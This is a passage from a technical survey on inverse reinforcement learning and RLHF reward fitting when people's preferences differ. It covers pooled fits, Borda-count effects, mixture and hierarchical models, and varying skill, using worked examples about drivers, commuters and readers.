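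Whether an analyst should use the pooled or the average weight depends on her purpose. The pooled weight reproduces the traffic on the river road, while the average weight gives a planner the reward that a typical driver gains from the view. Neither is safe to use on a different road. Suppose the town doubles the river road's view, raising its feature value to 2. The sightseers now take the road on 99.8 per cent of trips and the others on 11.9 per cent. Its overall share falls to 56 per cent, because the sightseers had almost no room to use it more while the others had plenty of room to use it less. The pooled weight instead predicts a rise to 71 per cent, and the average weight predicts a rise to 88 per cent.

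### An empty middle

In the second example, commuters choose among trains at seven, eight and nine o'clock. The only feature is the number of hours after eight, which is −1, 0 or 1. Half of the commuters are late risers with a weight of 4 on this feature, and half are early risers with a weight of −4.

| | Seven | Eight | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early risers | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Late risers | 0.03% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
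| All commuters | 49.1% | 1.8% | 49.1% |
| Pooled model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The average departure time is exactly eight, so the pooled weight is 0 and the model predicts that a third of the commuters take the middle train, which hardly anybody does. More data would not help, because changing the weight on this feature can shift commuters towards the early or the late train, but no value makes both more popular than the middle one.

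In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for choices between two options at a time. A mixture of people who each follow the standard choice model does not in general follow that model. They call the belief that it does the "preference homogeneity assumption". In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when the assumed model is wrong, fitting it finds the version with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real choice probabilities, weighting each pair of options by how often people compared it. The pooled maximum-entropy fit likewise finds the closest distribution of exponential form, which for the commuters is still not close to the real distribution.

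An analyst who notices the empty train might add a feature that marks the eight o'clock departure. With a weight of −3.31 on that feature, the pooled model would match all three shares. But that weight would represent a dislike of eight o'clock that no commuter has, and the model would imply that the same person might well leave at seven on Monday and nine on Tuesday.

The added feature does more harm if it stands for something people care about. Suppose the eight o'clock train has a quiet carriage, and every commuter likes quiet carriages, giving them a weight of 1. The train's share rises from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent. To reproduce that small share, the pooled fit gives quiet carriages a weight of −2.31. If the railway then ran two nine o'clock trains, identical except that one had a quiet carriage, 73 per cent of the people choosing between them would pick that one, but the model predicts 9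 per cent.

Researchers who study chatbots have found the same kind of failure. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Ge and co-authors about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Under the standard fitting rule and many others like it, the fitted reward can reverse a preference that everyone in the population shares. The same weights must fit all the comparisons, so larger disagreements elsewhere can override a unanimous preference. This cannot happen when each option has its own free score. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this guarantee to learn shared safety preferences from a crowd that disagrees about other things. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that a suitable reweighting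 of the fitting rule makes the fitted reward respect unanimous preferences again.

### Whose trips, and on which roads

The sightseers and the other drivers made equal numbers of trips. The pooled weight would be 2.03 if the sightseers had made nine tenths of the recorded trips, and −0.68 if they had made one tenth. The town's apparent taste for river views can thus change sign depending on who drives more, or on whose phone records the trips. An analyst can remove the effect of unequal records by giving every driver equal weight in the likelihood, but only if she knows which driver made each trip. Even then, the flattening of m remains.

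A different error arises when people with different preferences also face different choices. The expected features then vary with the options each agent has, and the pooled gradient becomes

Σ s_i (f̄_i − expected features under θ, given agent i's options).

At the maximum of the likelihood, only the sum of the agents' gradients has to be zero. The fit can therefore account for a difference between the agents by weighting any feature that differs between their situations.

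Suppose the sightseers all live in the east of the town, where the river road is as fast as the alternative, and the others live in the west, where it takes 10 minutes longer. Nobody minds the extra minutes. The analyst fits one weight for the view and one for minutes. The log odds of taking the river road (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's) are 3 in the east and −1 in the west. A weight of 3 on the view and −0.4 per minute fits both exactly, since 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.

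The model fits perfectly, so comparing predicted with observed traffic in the two districts would reveal no error. But it describes a town where everyone loves the river and hates delay. If the council paid to remove the 10-minute delay in the west, the model would predict that the river road's share there would rise from 27 to 95 per cent, when it would actually stay at 27.

Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's weights do not depend on her destination, so they could learn one set of weights from trips to many places. This assumption is mild for a single driver, but with a fleet it also matters whether the drivers who like highways are the ones who take the airport fares. If they are, their preference for highways may be misattributed to other distinctive features of the roads near the airport. Observing the same drivers both near the airport and elsewhere, or assigning fares at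 random, would help separate the two explanations.

### Why pool at all?

A pooled fit still matches the average feature totals of the recorded trips, so its expected reward equals their average reward under any single set of weights applied to everyone. A road authority that wants to know the total miles driven on local streets, or a fleet owner whose fuel bill depends on miles and turns, can therefore use the pooled model for the situations it was fitted to, even if the drivers' preferences differ.

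Pooling also reduces the data needed from each driver. The taxi study's training set had about 1,850 trips, so a separate fit for each driver would have had roughly 74 trips to estimate 22 weights. Pooling is sensible when drivers differ little. Suppose a driver's true weight on the river view is 0.4 and the pooled weight of her town is 0.5. Using the town's weight gives an error of 0.1, and she would have to record about 400 choices between the two roads before a fit to her own data typically had a smaller error. A driver with a weight of −1 in a town with a pooled weight of 0.45 would need only a few choices.

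However, the promise about rewards fails when each person judges the result by her own weights. The sightseers get an average of 2.86 from the view on their own trips (3 × 0.953), and the other drivers get −0.27 on theirs. If a fleet of driverless taxis followed the pooled policy and took the river road on 61.1 per cent of trips for everybody, the sightseers would get 1.83 and the others −0.61. The average over all passengers would fall from 1.29 to 0.61, although the features match exactly. Both groups would be worse off, partly because the policy ignores who likes the view when it chooses a road, whereas the original drivers chose for themselves.

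The same policy predicts individual drivers poorly. No driver takes the river road on 61 per cent of her trips, so a navigation app that assumed this rate would be wrong about every driver. Ziebart and colleagues noted that route recommendations could be personalised by observing a single user, which avoids the problem for users with enough recorded trips.

### Pairwise comparisons and the Borda count

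Most recent work on pooled preferences concerns chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, a program fits a reward r to their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to earn that reward. Under the usual choice model, called Bradley-Terry, an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). This is the maximum-entropy formula for two options, which also described the choice between the two roads.

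Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this fit recovers when the answers depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that, with unlimited data and a reward that can assign any score to each response, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

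The proof uses the same gradient as before. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to r(a) is proportional to a's win rate in the data minus its expected win rate under the model, so the two rates are equal at the maximum. The expected win rate rises with r(a), so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. The fit therefore matches features, with wins as the features. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of win rates back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who all assumed that one reward had generated the choices.

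The Borda result does not carry over unchanged to trajectories, because a driver usually picks from all the routes at once. A pooled fit with a free reward for every route would reproduce each route's share of the trips, so it would rank routes by how many people choose each one, as plurality voting does. In the train example, only 4.7 per cent of commuters take the eight o'clock train with its quiet carriage when they can choose from the whole timetable, and it comes last. If the same commuters instead chose between two trains at a time, the eight o'clock train would beat each of the others 52 per cent of the time and come first.

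In this case a railway that can run only one train would do better to follow the survey, because the eight o'clock has the highest average reward (1, against 0 for each of the others). Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the fit always agrees with the average if the differences due to hidden context are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Otherwise the two can disagree. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's reward for an option with its rank among that person's options before averaging, so it tends to underweight very strong likes and dislikes.

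Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so a chatbot trained on the fitted reward learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the poorer students. They warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous, and note that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under Borda's rule.

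### Compromises and the choice of alternatives

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the pooled fit favours a compromise. Three equally common types of user rate short, medium and long summaries. One type gives them 0, 1 and 4, another 4, 1 and 0, and the last 0, 1 and 0. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But users choose a medium summary over each of the others about 50.3 per cent of the time, so the fit ranks it first, even though no type likes it strongly.

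Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. Long summaries would leave two of the three types with nothing, while medium ones give everybody something. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. Shirali and colleagues defend the average as the target for a single policy. They argue that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards rank the options the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. They accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

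The influence of options that nobody ends up with is harder to defend. The Borda count depends on which alternatives the annotators happened to see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user disagree about the best of three responses, and raising the frequency of the third response in the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

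### How much average reward a pooled fit loses

No method can always find the option with the highest average reward from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for annotators who choose without error, and Halpern and colleagues explain why noise does not generally solve the problem. In the river road example, a town where every driver had a weight of 0.45 would produce the same 61.1 per cent share as the divided town, where the average weight is 1.

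*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) makes the corresponding point about an even split, which could come from people who are all indifferent or from two opposed camps. It shows that asking the same person twice distinguishes these cases. In the divided town, a driver who has taken the river road once has an 80 per cent chance of taking it again, compared with 61 per cent in the uniform town.

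Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user" and define distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward that the method achieves. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, all users share an inverse temperature β, and each user makes one comparison. Every method then has a distortion of at least

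(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

for some population. At β = 5, where a user picks the better of two options with rewards 1 and 0 more than 99 per cent of the time, this is about 2.5, so a method may get only 40 per cent of the achievable average. The standard pooled fit has a worse bound, which grows at least in proportion to β and at most to its square.

These are worst cases, and the measured losses are smaller. Shirali and colleagues created three artificial types of user, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length, and trained reward models on their comparisons of real chatbot responses. The pooled model agreed with the average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. A model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9 per cent, but it needed an answer from every type for each comparison.

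Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested pooling on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Each person had her own weights on money and delay, and the goal was to recover the average of the 98 sets of weights. As data accumulated, the angle between the pooled weights and this average stopped shrinking at about 7 degrees. Adding response times reduced it to about 4 degrees. People decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times contain some of the information about strength that choices omit. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, and that the questions people face are unrelated to their preferences. A laboratory can arrange the second condition, but the drivers in the east and west of the town would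 violate it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a larger effect when the hidden context was the instruction given to annotators. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7 per cent of the prompts, and a model trained on the helpfulness half did so for 52.4 per cent. A model trained on both halves did so for 25.1 per cent, far more often than the harmlessness model, but it was also much better than that model at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts (68.2 against 49.5 per cent).

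Their remedy estimates a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution signals that hidden context matters for that response. When they scored each response by the low end of its distribution, the better of their two versions gave the harmful answer the higher score for 13.4 per cent of the prompts, and helpfulness fell only slightly, to 66.2 per cent. The method doesn't require knowing which instruction an annotator had followed.

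When the groups are known, a developer can give each group what it prefers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of people, who each value a different one of two responses at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that ignores type earns an average of 0.5, while one that uses it can earn 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, their group-aware method had a distortion of 1.08 in the worst-served group, against 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mix of coffees. Fitting each group separately doesn't work well because people belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce more than a thousand combinations, most with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead learn a single policy that uses all of a person's memberships.

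## Fitting several rewards with groups, mixtures and shared components

An analyst who knows which drivers are sightseers can fit their reward separately and avoid the averaging, but trip records rarely contain such labels. She could instead fit every driver separately, but most drivers record too few trips to estimate 22 weights. Some compromises sort agents into a few types with one reward each, while others give every agent her own reward but tie it to everyone else's. All of them suit agents whose choices do not affect one another's options.

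### A likelihood with several types

Suppose the population contains K types. Type k makes up a share ρ_k of the drivers and has reward weights θ_k. The analyst does not know which type driver i belongs to, so she averages over the possibilities:

P(trips of driver i) = Σ ρ_k × Π p(τ | θ_k).

The sum is over types, the product is over the driver's trips, and p(τ | θ_k) is the usual exponential formula with type k's weights. Summing the logarithm of each driver's probability over all drivers gives the mixture log-likelihood.

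Maximising it directly is awkward because the best weights for a type depend on which agents belong to that type, which in turn depends on the weights. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for data with missing labels, alternates between estimating membership and fitting the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) applied EM to inverse reinforcement learning.

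The expectation step holds the weights fixed and calculates the probability that driver i belongs to type k:

q_ik = ρ_k × Π p(τ | θ_k) / P(trips of driver i).

The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed. Each type's new share is the average of its q_ik over drivers. Its new weights come from an ordinary fit to everybody's trips, in which a trip by driver i counts q_ik times. The gradient for type k is

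Σ q_ik × (features of the trip − expected features under θ_k),

summed over all trips. Each type thus matches the average features of its probable members. The analyst repeats the two steps until the weights settle. She can reuse any program that fits a single reward, provided it accepts weighted data.

### One trip or three

Suppose the analyst knows the two weights in the divided town, 3 for the sightseers and −1 for the others, and sees a driver take the river road once. Dividing the sightseers' rate of river trips by the others' gives odds of 0.953/0.269, or about 3.5 to 1, that the driver is a sightseer. If she takes the river road on all three of three mornings, the odds rise to about 44 to 1, and the probability that she is a sightseer rises from 78 to 98 per cent.

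Repeated trips matter even more when the analyst has to learn the weights. Suppose she starts from guesses of 1 and 0 and has records from very many drivers.

| Round of EM | Weights with one trip per driver | Weights with three trips per driver |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 and −0.02 | 1.45 and −0.37 |
| 2 | 0.98 and −0.02 | 2.07 and −0.78 |
| Convergence | 0.98 and −0.02 | 3.00 and −1.00 |

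With one trip per driver, the data contain only the overall share of river trips. Many pairs of weights reproduce that share, so EM stops at the first such pair it reaches. With three trips per driver, the data also contain repeat choices, which distinguish a divided town from a uniform one. The extra trips help only if the records show which trips belong to the same driver.

Rare types need longer records. If only one driver in twenty were a sightseer, the chance that a driver was one would be 16 per cent after a single river trip, 70 per cent after three in a row and 99 per cent after about six. With shorter records, much of the data that EM uses to fit the rare type's reward comes from people of other types.

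The starting guesses also matter. If both types start with the same weight, every driver is equally likely to belong to either, both refits return the pooled weight of 0.45, and the types never separate. EM can also settle on a grouping that is better than any similar one but worse than a very different one, so analysts usually run it from many random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) propose a remedy that takes less computation. They first cluster the demonstrations by their features, then start EM from those clusters.

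### Sorting demonstrations by intention

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues treated each trajectory as a separate unit, because one person may drive carefully to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next. Treating trips separately gives up the evidence from a driver's other trips, though the many choices within a long trajectory still provide evidence.

The simplest test used a grid of 25 cells with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert walked around the puddles and another ignored them. EM was given 12 unlabelled trajectories, five from the first expert and seven from the second, and was set to find five types. It found two distinct policies, and the other three types were copies of these. It also treated ambiguous trajectories sensibly. After one round, it gave a path that either expert might have taken a 30 per cent chance of belonging to the expert who avoided puddles.

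In a second test, one person drove a simulated car in four styles, either avoiding or seeking collisions and either staying on the road or not minding leaving it. EM sorted the recordings into at most six types. The researchers then gave it a new recording of the driver avoiding collisions but not minding leaving the road. They averaged the types' rewards, weighted by the recording's membership probabilities, and computed the best policy for that average. In the river example, the same averaging gives a new driver a weight of about 2.1 on the view after one river trip and 2.9 after three.

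The resulting policy served the driver better than one learned from the new recording alone or from all the recordings pooled. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven inference methods inside EM, and the two based on likelihood worked best. One was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which had lagged behind in an earlier test with shorter trajectories. The driving test supports mixtures over pooling, but it was an easy case because one person acted out four styles that differed as much as possible.

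### Letting the data choose the number of types

The analyst has to set the number of types before running EM. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed this requirement with a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over groupings that allows any number of groups. Before the analyst looks at a driver's trips, the chance that the driver belongs to an existing type is proportional to the number of drivers already in it, and the chance that she belongs to a new type is proportional to a constant α. If six drivers belong to one type, three belong to another, and α is 1, the tenth driver belongs to the first type with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.3, and a new type with probability 0.1.

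The program then uses the trajectories to sample groupings and rewards. For each trajectory, it proposes a type at random with the probabilities above, and draws a random reward if the type is new. It accepts the proposal if the new reward makes the trajectory more likely than the old one did, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. It then moves each type's reward slightly towards a better fit, with some random noise, and accepts or rejects that change by a similar rule. Over many rounds, the program visits each combination of grouping and rewards with a frequency roughly proportional to its probability given the data.

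Choi and Kim compared this method with EM on a simulated highway. Three artificial drivers differed in preferred lane, preferred speed and whether they avoided collisions. Each supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The researchers measured value loss, the true reward a driver would lose by following the policy learned for that driver. The table gives averages over ten datasets.

| Method | Value loss | Types found | Value loss for a new trajectory |
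|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each trajectory | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM with at most 3 types | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM with at most 6 types | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of types. It often merged two drivers and could not separate them again, which Choi and Kim attribute to local optima. It did better when allowed six types, which gave it spare groups, and it ended up using about three. But it still did worse than fitting every trajectory separately. The Dirichlet process beat the separate fits, though by much less than it beat EM. A mixture can therefore be worse than not grouping if the analyst optimises it badly.

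On a harder problem, the video game *Mario Bros.*, four players with different aims supplied three recordings each. The Dirichlet process grouped the recordings by player, except that it put one of the coin collector's recordings with the expert player's and split the enemy hunter's three recordings into two groups. EM failed to group the recordings by player even after 100 restarts, whether Choi and Kim allowed it four types or eight.

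Grouping helps only when there is enough data to group agents correctly. In a third test, on a 64-cell grid, neither EM nor the Dirichlet process did much better than separate fits when each agent supplied only a few trajectories. Both improved as each agent supplied more.

This approach is also hard to apply to large problems. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Bayesian methods of this kind have rarely been used with continuous states and actions because they require so much computation. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces how much must be learned for each type. One neural network turns the state into reward features that all types share, and a smaller network for each type turns these features into a reward. New types are added by the same rule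 as in the Dirichlet process.

### When the number of types is wrong

A mixture with too few types averages different agents together, as the pooled fit does. Extra types can be harmless for prediction, as in the puddle test, where three of the five types were duplicates. But they divide the data, and an analyst who assumed that every fitted type was distinct would report five kinds of walker when there were two.

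*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* measures the effect of using too few types. Its method starts from the pooled likelihood but fits a mixture by EM, and the analyst sets the number of types. The types have different reward weights but share a set of forbidden states. After each round, the program forbids any cells that no demonstrator has visited and whose removal makes the data more probable. In the test, ten trajectories came from a simulated walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The mixture recovered the walkers' opposite preferences and identified the water as forbidden, but it also forbade some harmless cells that neither walker had entered.

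Over 50 repetitions, two types gave an average log-likelihood of −203.699 per trajectory, against −203.732 for one type, so the second type made a typical trajectory only about 3 per cent more probable. The error in the inferred constraints fell from 0.0267 to 0.0233, a difference much smaller than its variation between repetitions. In a separate comparison, the paper reports an error of 0.027 for its method, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older ones. With a single type, the method does about as well, so modelling several types can explain little of that advantage.

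Mone and colleagues propose grouping behaviour before inferring any rewards, to avoid both choosing the number of groups and the difficulties of EM. They train a neural network to summarise each trajectory as a point, placing two slightly altered views of the same trajectory close together and different trajectories further apart. They then link each point to its nearest neighbours, split the resulting graph into communities, and fit one reward to each community with an existing method. If a later demonstration shows new behaviour, they can add a new group without retraining everything.

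They compared their method with Ess-InfoGAIL, an adversarial method that needs the number of kinds beforehand. They set that number to 3, 6 and 12, which did not always match the true number. Their method, which does not need this number, grouped trajectories and learned rewards better. They also argue that separating grouping from reward fitting makes failures easier to diagnose, because an analyst can inspect the groups before fitting any reward.

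However, similar behaviour need not mean similar preferences. A driver who likes driving by the river and one who dislikes it may take the same route where only one road is open. Conversely, two drivers who both want the fastest route will follow very different trajectories if one lives in the east of town and the other in the west. A mixture of rewards can put these two in one type, because one set of weights explains both routes, but a method that compares only the trajectories cannot detect this. Grouping by behaviour is safer when everybody faces much the same situation.

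### Pulling individual rewards towards a common mean

Drivers' tastes may vary gradually rather than fall into types. A hierarchical model gives each driver her own weights but assumes that all the drivers' weights come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread the analyst estimates from the whole population. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) develops models of this kind for people who do different tasks and for people who do the same task differently.

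Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the simplest version, the weights follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, and a driver's own trips give an estimate w with error variance e. The combined estimate is approximately

m + (w − m) × v / (v + e).

Suppose a town's weights on the river view have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. A driver takes the river road on 16 of 20 trips. Estimated from her trips alone, her weight is 1.39, with an error variance of about 0.31, so the model moves 44 per cent of the way from the town's mean to that figure and estimates 0.89. If she had taken the river road on 160 of 200 trips, the model's estimate would be 1.29, because the town's mean has less influence when there is more data on the driver.

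Partial pooling also helps with consistent drivers. If a driver takes the river road on all three of her recorded trips, there is no finite best weight when fitting to her trips alone. The hierarchical model gives her a weight of about 0.74.

The choice of distribution matters most for drivers with few trips. In the town divided equally between weights of 3 and −1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. A bell curve with these values implies that about 68 per cent of drivers have weights between −1 and 3, although no driver does. It would therefore pull the estimate for a driver with few trips towards a weight that nobody has. A mixture would describe this town better. If tastes did follow a bell curve, a mixture would divide drivers into arbitrary groups, and an analyst would tend to find more groups with more data.

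Choi and Kim object that the model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf does not group trajectories that probably share a reward. An analyst can combine the two ideas by giving each group its own mean reward and letting its members' rewards vary around that mean, but this adds quantities to estimate from the same trips.

### Separating the task from the style

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, divide the reward itself into a shared part and an individual part. All tennis players want to win the point, but some rush to the net and others wait at the back. The reward for strategy i is

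R_i = R_task + α_i × R̃_i,

where R̃_i is the reward peculiar to that strategy and α_i sets its importance. Each of these rewards is a neural network. The researchers train them with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and add a penalty on the size of the strategy rewards. A preference common to all the strategies then costs less if the task reward represents it, so the shared part tends to end up there.

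The penalty is essential because demonstrations determine only the sum of the task and strategy rewards. Adding 1 to the weight on speed in the task reward and subtracting 1 from it in every strategy reward would not change anyone's behaviour. In the river example, a penalty on the squared differences would set the shared weight at 1 and put the two types 2 above and 2 below it. If nine strategies in ten belonged to sightseers, the shared weight would be 2.6. The task reward is therefore partly an average of the strategies in the data. It is easier to interpret when everybody pursues one goal and differs only in details, as the method assumes.

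Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with known true rewards. One was balancing a pole on a cart, using 20 strategies such as leaning the pole slightly to one side. The other was moving a one-legged robot forward by hopping or crawling. Across trajectories of varying quality, the learned task reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for the robot. A single reward learned from all the strategies together reached only 0.51 and 0.89, so separating the parts helped more with the pole, where there were many strategies.

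They also compared the individual parts with the 20 true preferences in the pole task. The average correlation was 0.779, versus 0.635 for rewards fitted to each strategy separately. Partial pooling should bring this kind of gain, though the statistical evidence for the gain is fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.043).

In a third experiment, ten students moved a robot's arm by hand to teach it three table tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 per cent successfully. The experiment shows that the method works with human demonstrations, but it provides little evidence about differences between people, because the researchers told each student which stroke to play and gave the program the labels. An analyst with unlabelled data would first have to find the strategies, for instance with a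 mixture model.

### Readers who pay and readers who wait

Adversarial learning can also work inside a mixture. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) studied 15 months of reading and payments on a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. Readers can pay for the next episode at once, wait until it becomes free, or give up the story. The study used neural networks because the state included the text of the chapters, which is too varied to list.

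The open-source package econirl includes a version of the method called AIRL-Het. According to the package's *AIRL-Het* page, each type has its own reward, policy and discriminator (a network trained to distinguish real behaviour from the policy's). As before, the expectation step multiplies the probabilities of a reader's choices under each type's policy. In the maximisation step, each discriminator trains on everyone's choices, weighted by the probability that the reader belongs to its type. The program also pulls together the membership probabilities of different trajectories by the same person, so it still benefits from repeated observations.

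A reader may buy an episode because she enjoys it or because she needs it to follow the next one. Choices alone do not separate these motives. The discriminator's score for a choice is

reward now + discount × h(next state) − h(current state),

where h absorbs what the reader expects from the rest of the story. Changes in the reward can cancel changes in h. Rawat and Rust point out that the original guarantee for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoided this problem only for rewards that do not depend on the action, which rules out any reward that includes paying. Lee and colleagues therefore fix two values for every type. Leaving the story gives a reward of zero, and nothing of value follows after a reader has left. With these anchors, the program can work backwards to the reward for reading.

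They found two main types of reader, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, which together accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In simulations with the learned rewards, free access to weaker episodes kept readers who were willing to pay from dropping out, so they bought more later. Rawat and Rust report that the model suggests charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. A single pooled reward would have hidden this effect, because it depends on which readers get the free episodes.

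The anchors also assume that readers are alike. The fit sets the value of leaving at zero for everyone, but leaving is worth more to readers who have a better story waiting on another platform. The fit will treat this difference as a weaker taste for the current story. Its predictions would then be misleading if a discount changed what readers could find elsewhere.

The econirl developers tested AIRL-Het on artificial readers of two known types, and it assigned 89.5 per cent of them to the correct type. They also measured the loss from using the learned rewards after a change. The largest loss was 0.007 when they removed an action and 0.015 when they altered a reward, but 0.119 when they changed how actions led from one state to the next. The package gives no standard errors for the rewards. Its developers advise against the method when people appear only once or briefly in the data, and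 warn that types with similar policies need much larger samples.

### Agents who change type

AIRL-Het assumes that a reader's type never changes. Applied to drivers, this assumption fails for a commuter who enjoys the river on Friday and hurries on Monday, if the analyst groups trips by driver. Choi and Kim assume that the reward stays fixed within a trajectory, which fails when a call from the office changes what a driver wants halfway through a trip.

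*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lets an agent switch between a fixed number of rewards. The current intention is a hidden state that changes from one moment to the next with certain probabilities, which EM estimates along with the rewards. The expectation step produces a membership probability for each moment instead of one for the whole trajectory. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves the number of rewards open. It divides observations into groups that simple rewards can explain, instead of searching for one complicated reward that explains them all.

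This flexibility weakens the evidence from repeated choices. Three river trips in a row gave odds of 44 to 1 that a driver was a sightseer, assuming she was the same type each morning. If drivers had a 20 per cent chance of switching type between mornings, the odds that she was a sightseer on the third morning would be only about 9 to 1. The analyst would need more data to learn the same rewards and would also have to estimate the rate of switching.

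*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compared fixed and changing rewards in data from students and hospital patients. One method, EM-EDM, uses EM to sort demonstrations by reward while it learns a policy for each group. It predicted students' decisions about how to work through a tutoring program better than methods that assumed a single reward. A second method, THEMES, divides each trajectory into stretches of similar behaviour and then groups the stretches, which allows a student's aim to change during the course. THEMES outperformed the methods with fixed rewards on one education dataset and three from hospitals. These tests show that allowing for change improves the learned policies, but they can't show whether the inferred changes of aim really happened, because the students' and clinicians' true rewards are unknown. A student who grows tired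 or learns the material may also begin to choose differently without a change of aim.

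## Agents who pursue the same reward with unequal skill

Two drivers can want the same things and still leave different records if one is more skilled. A mixture of rewards would describe the less skilled driver as someone with weaker tastes. An analyst who believes that everyone shares the same tastes can instead keep one set of weights θ and give each agent i an inverse temperature β_i:

p(τ | agent i) = exp(β_i θ · f(τ)) / Z_i.

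If skill varies but the fit sets every β_i to the same number, it can misstate what everybody wants, even with unlimited data.

### An eightfold preference that nobody has

Suppose every driver in a town puts a weight of 1 on both a kilometre of river view and a kilometre of smooth surface. Locals have an inverse temperature of 4 and newcomers one of 0.5. On every recorded trip, locals chose between two roads that differ by one kilometre of river view, while newcomers chose between two roads that differ by one kilometre of smooth surface. The locals take the better road on 98.2 per cent of their trips, and the newcomers on 62.2 per cent.

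To reproduce both shares, a fit with a shared inverse temperature of 1 needs a weight of 4 on the view and 0.5 on the surface, and these weights match the data perfectly. A shared inverse temperature of 2 would halve both weights, to 2 and 0.25, so the view would still seem to matter eight times as much as the surface.

A planner with money for either one kilometre of river view or five kilometres of smooth surface would choose the view, because the model scores it at 4 and the surface at 2.5. Drivers would gain five times as much from the surface. They would split evenly between a road with one kilometre of view and a road with one kilometre of smooth surface, but the model predicts that 97 per cent would choose the view.

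The error is this large because the skilled drivers chose about one feature and the unskilled drivers about the other. If both groups made both kinds of choice equally often, each better road would get 80.2 per cent of the trips, both weights would come out at 1.40, and the trade-off would be right, but only because the true weights are equal. If the surface's true weight were 2, the pooled weights would be 1.40 and 1.86, a ratio of 1.33 instead of 2. As with pooled preferences, averaging shrinks the larger weight more.

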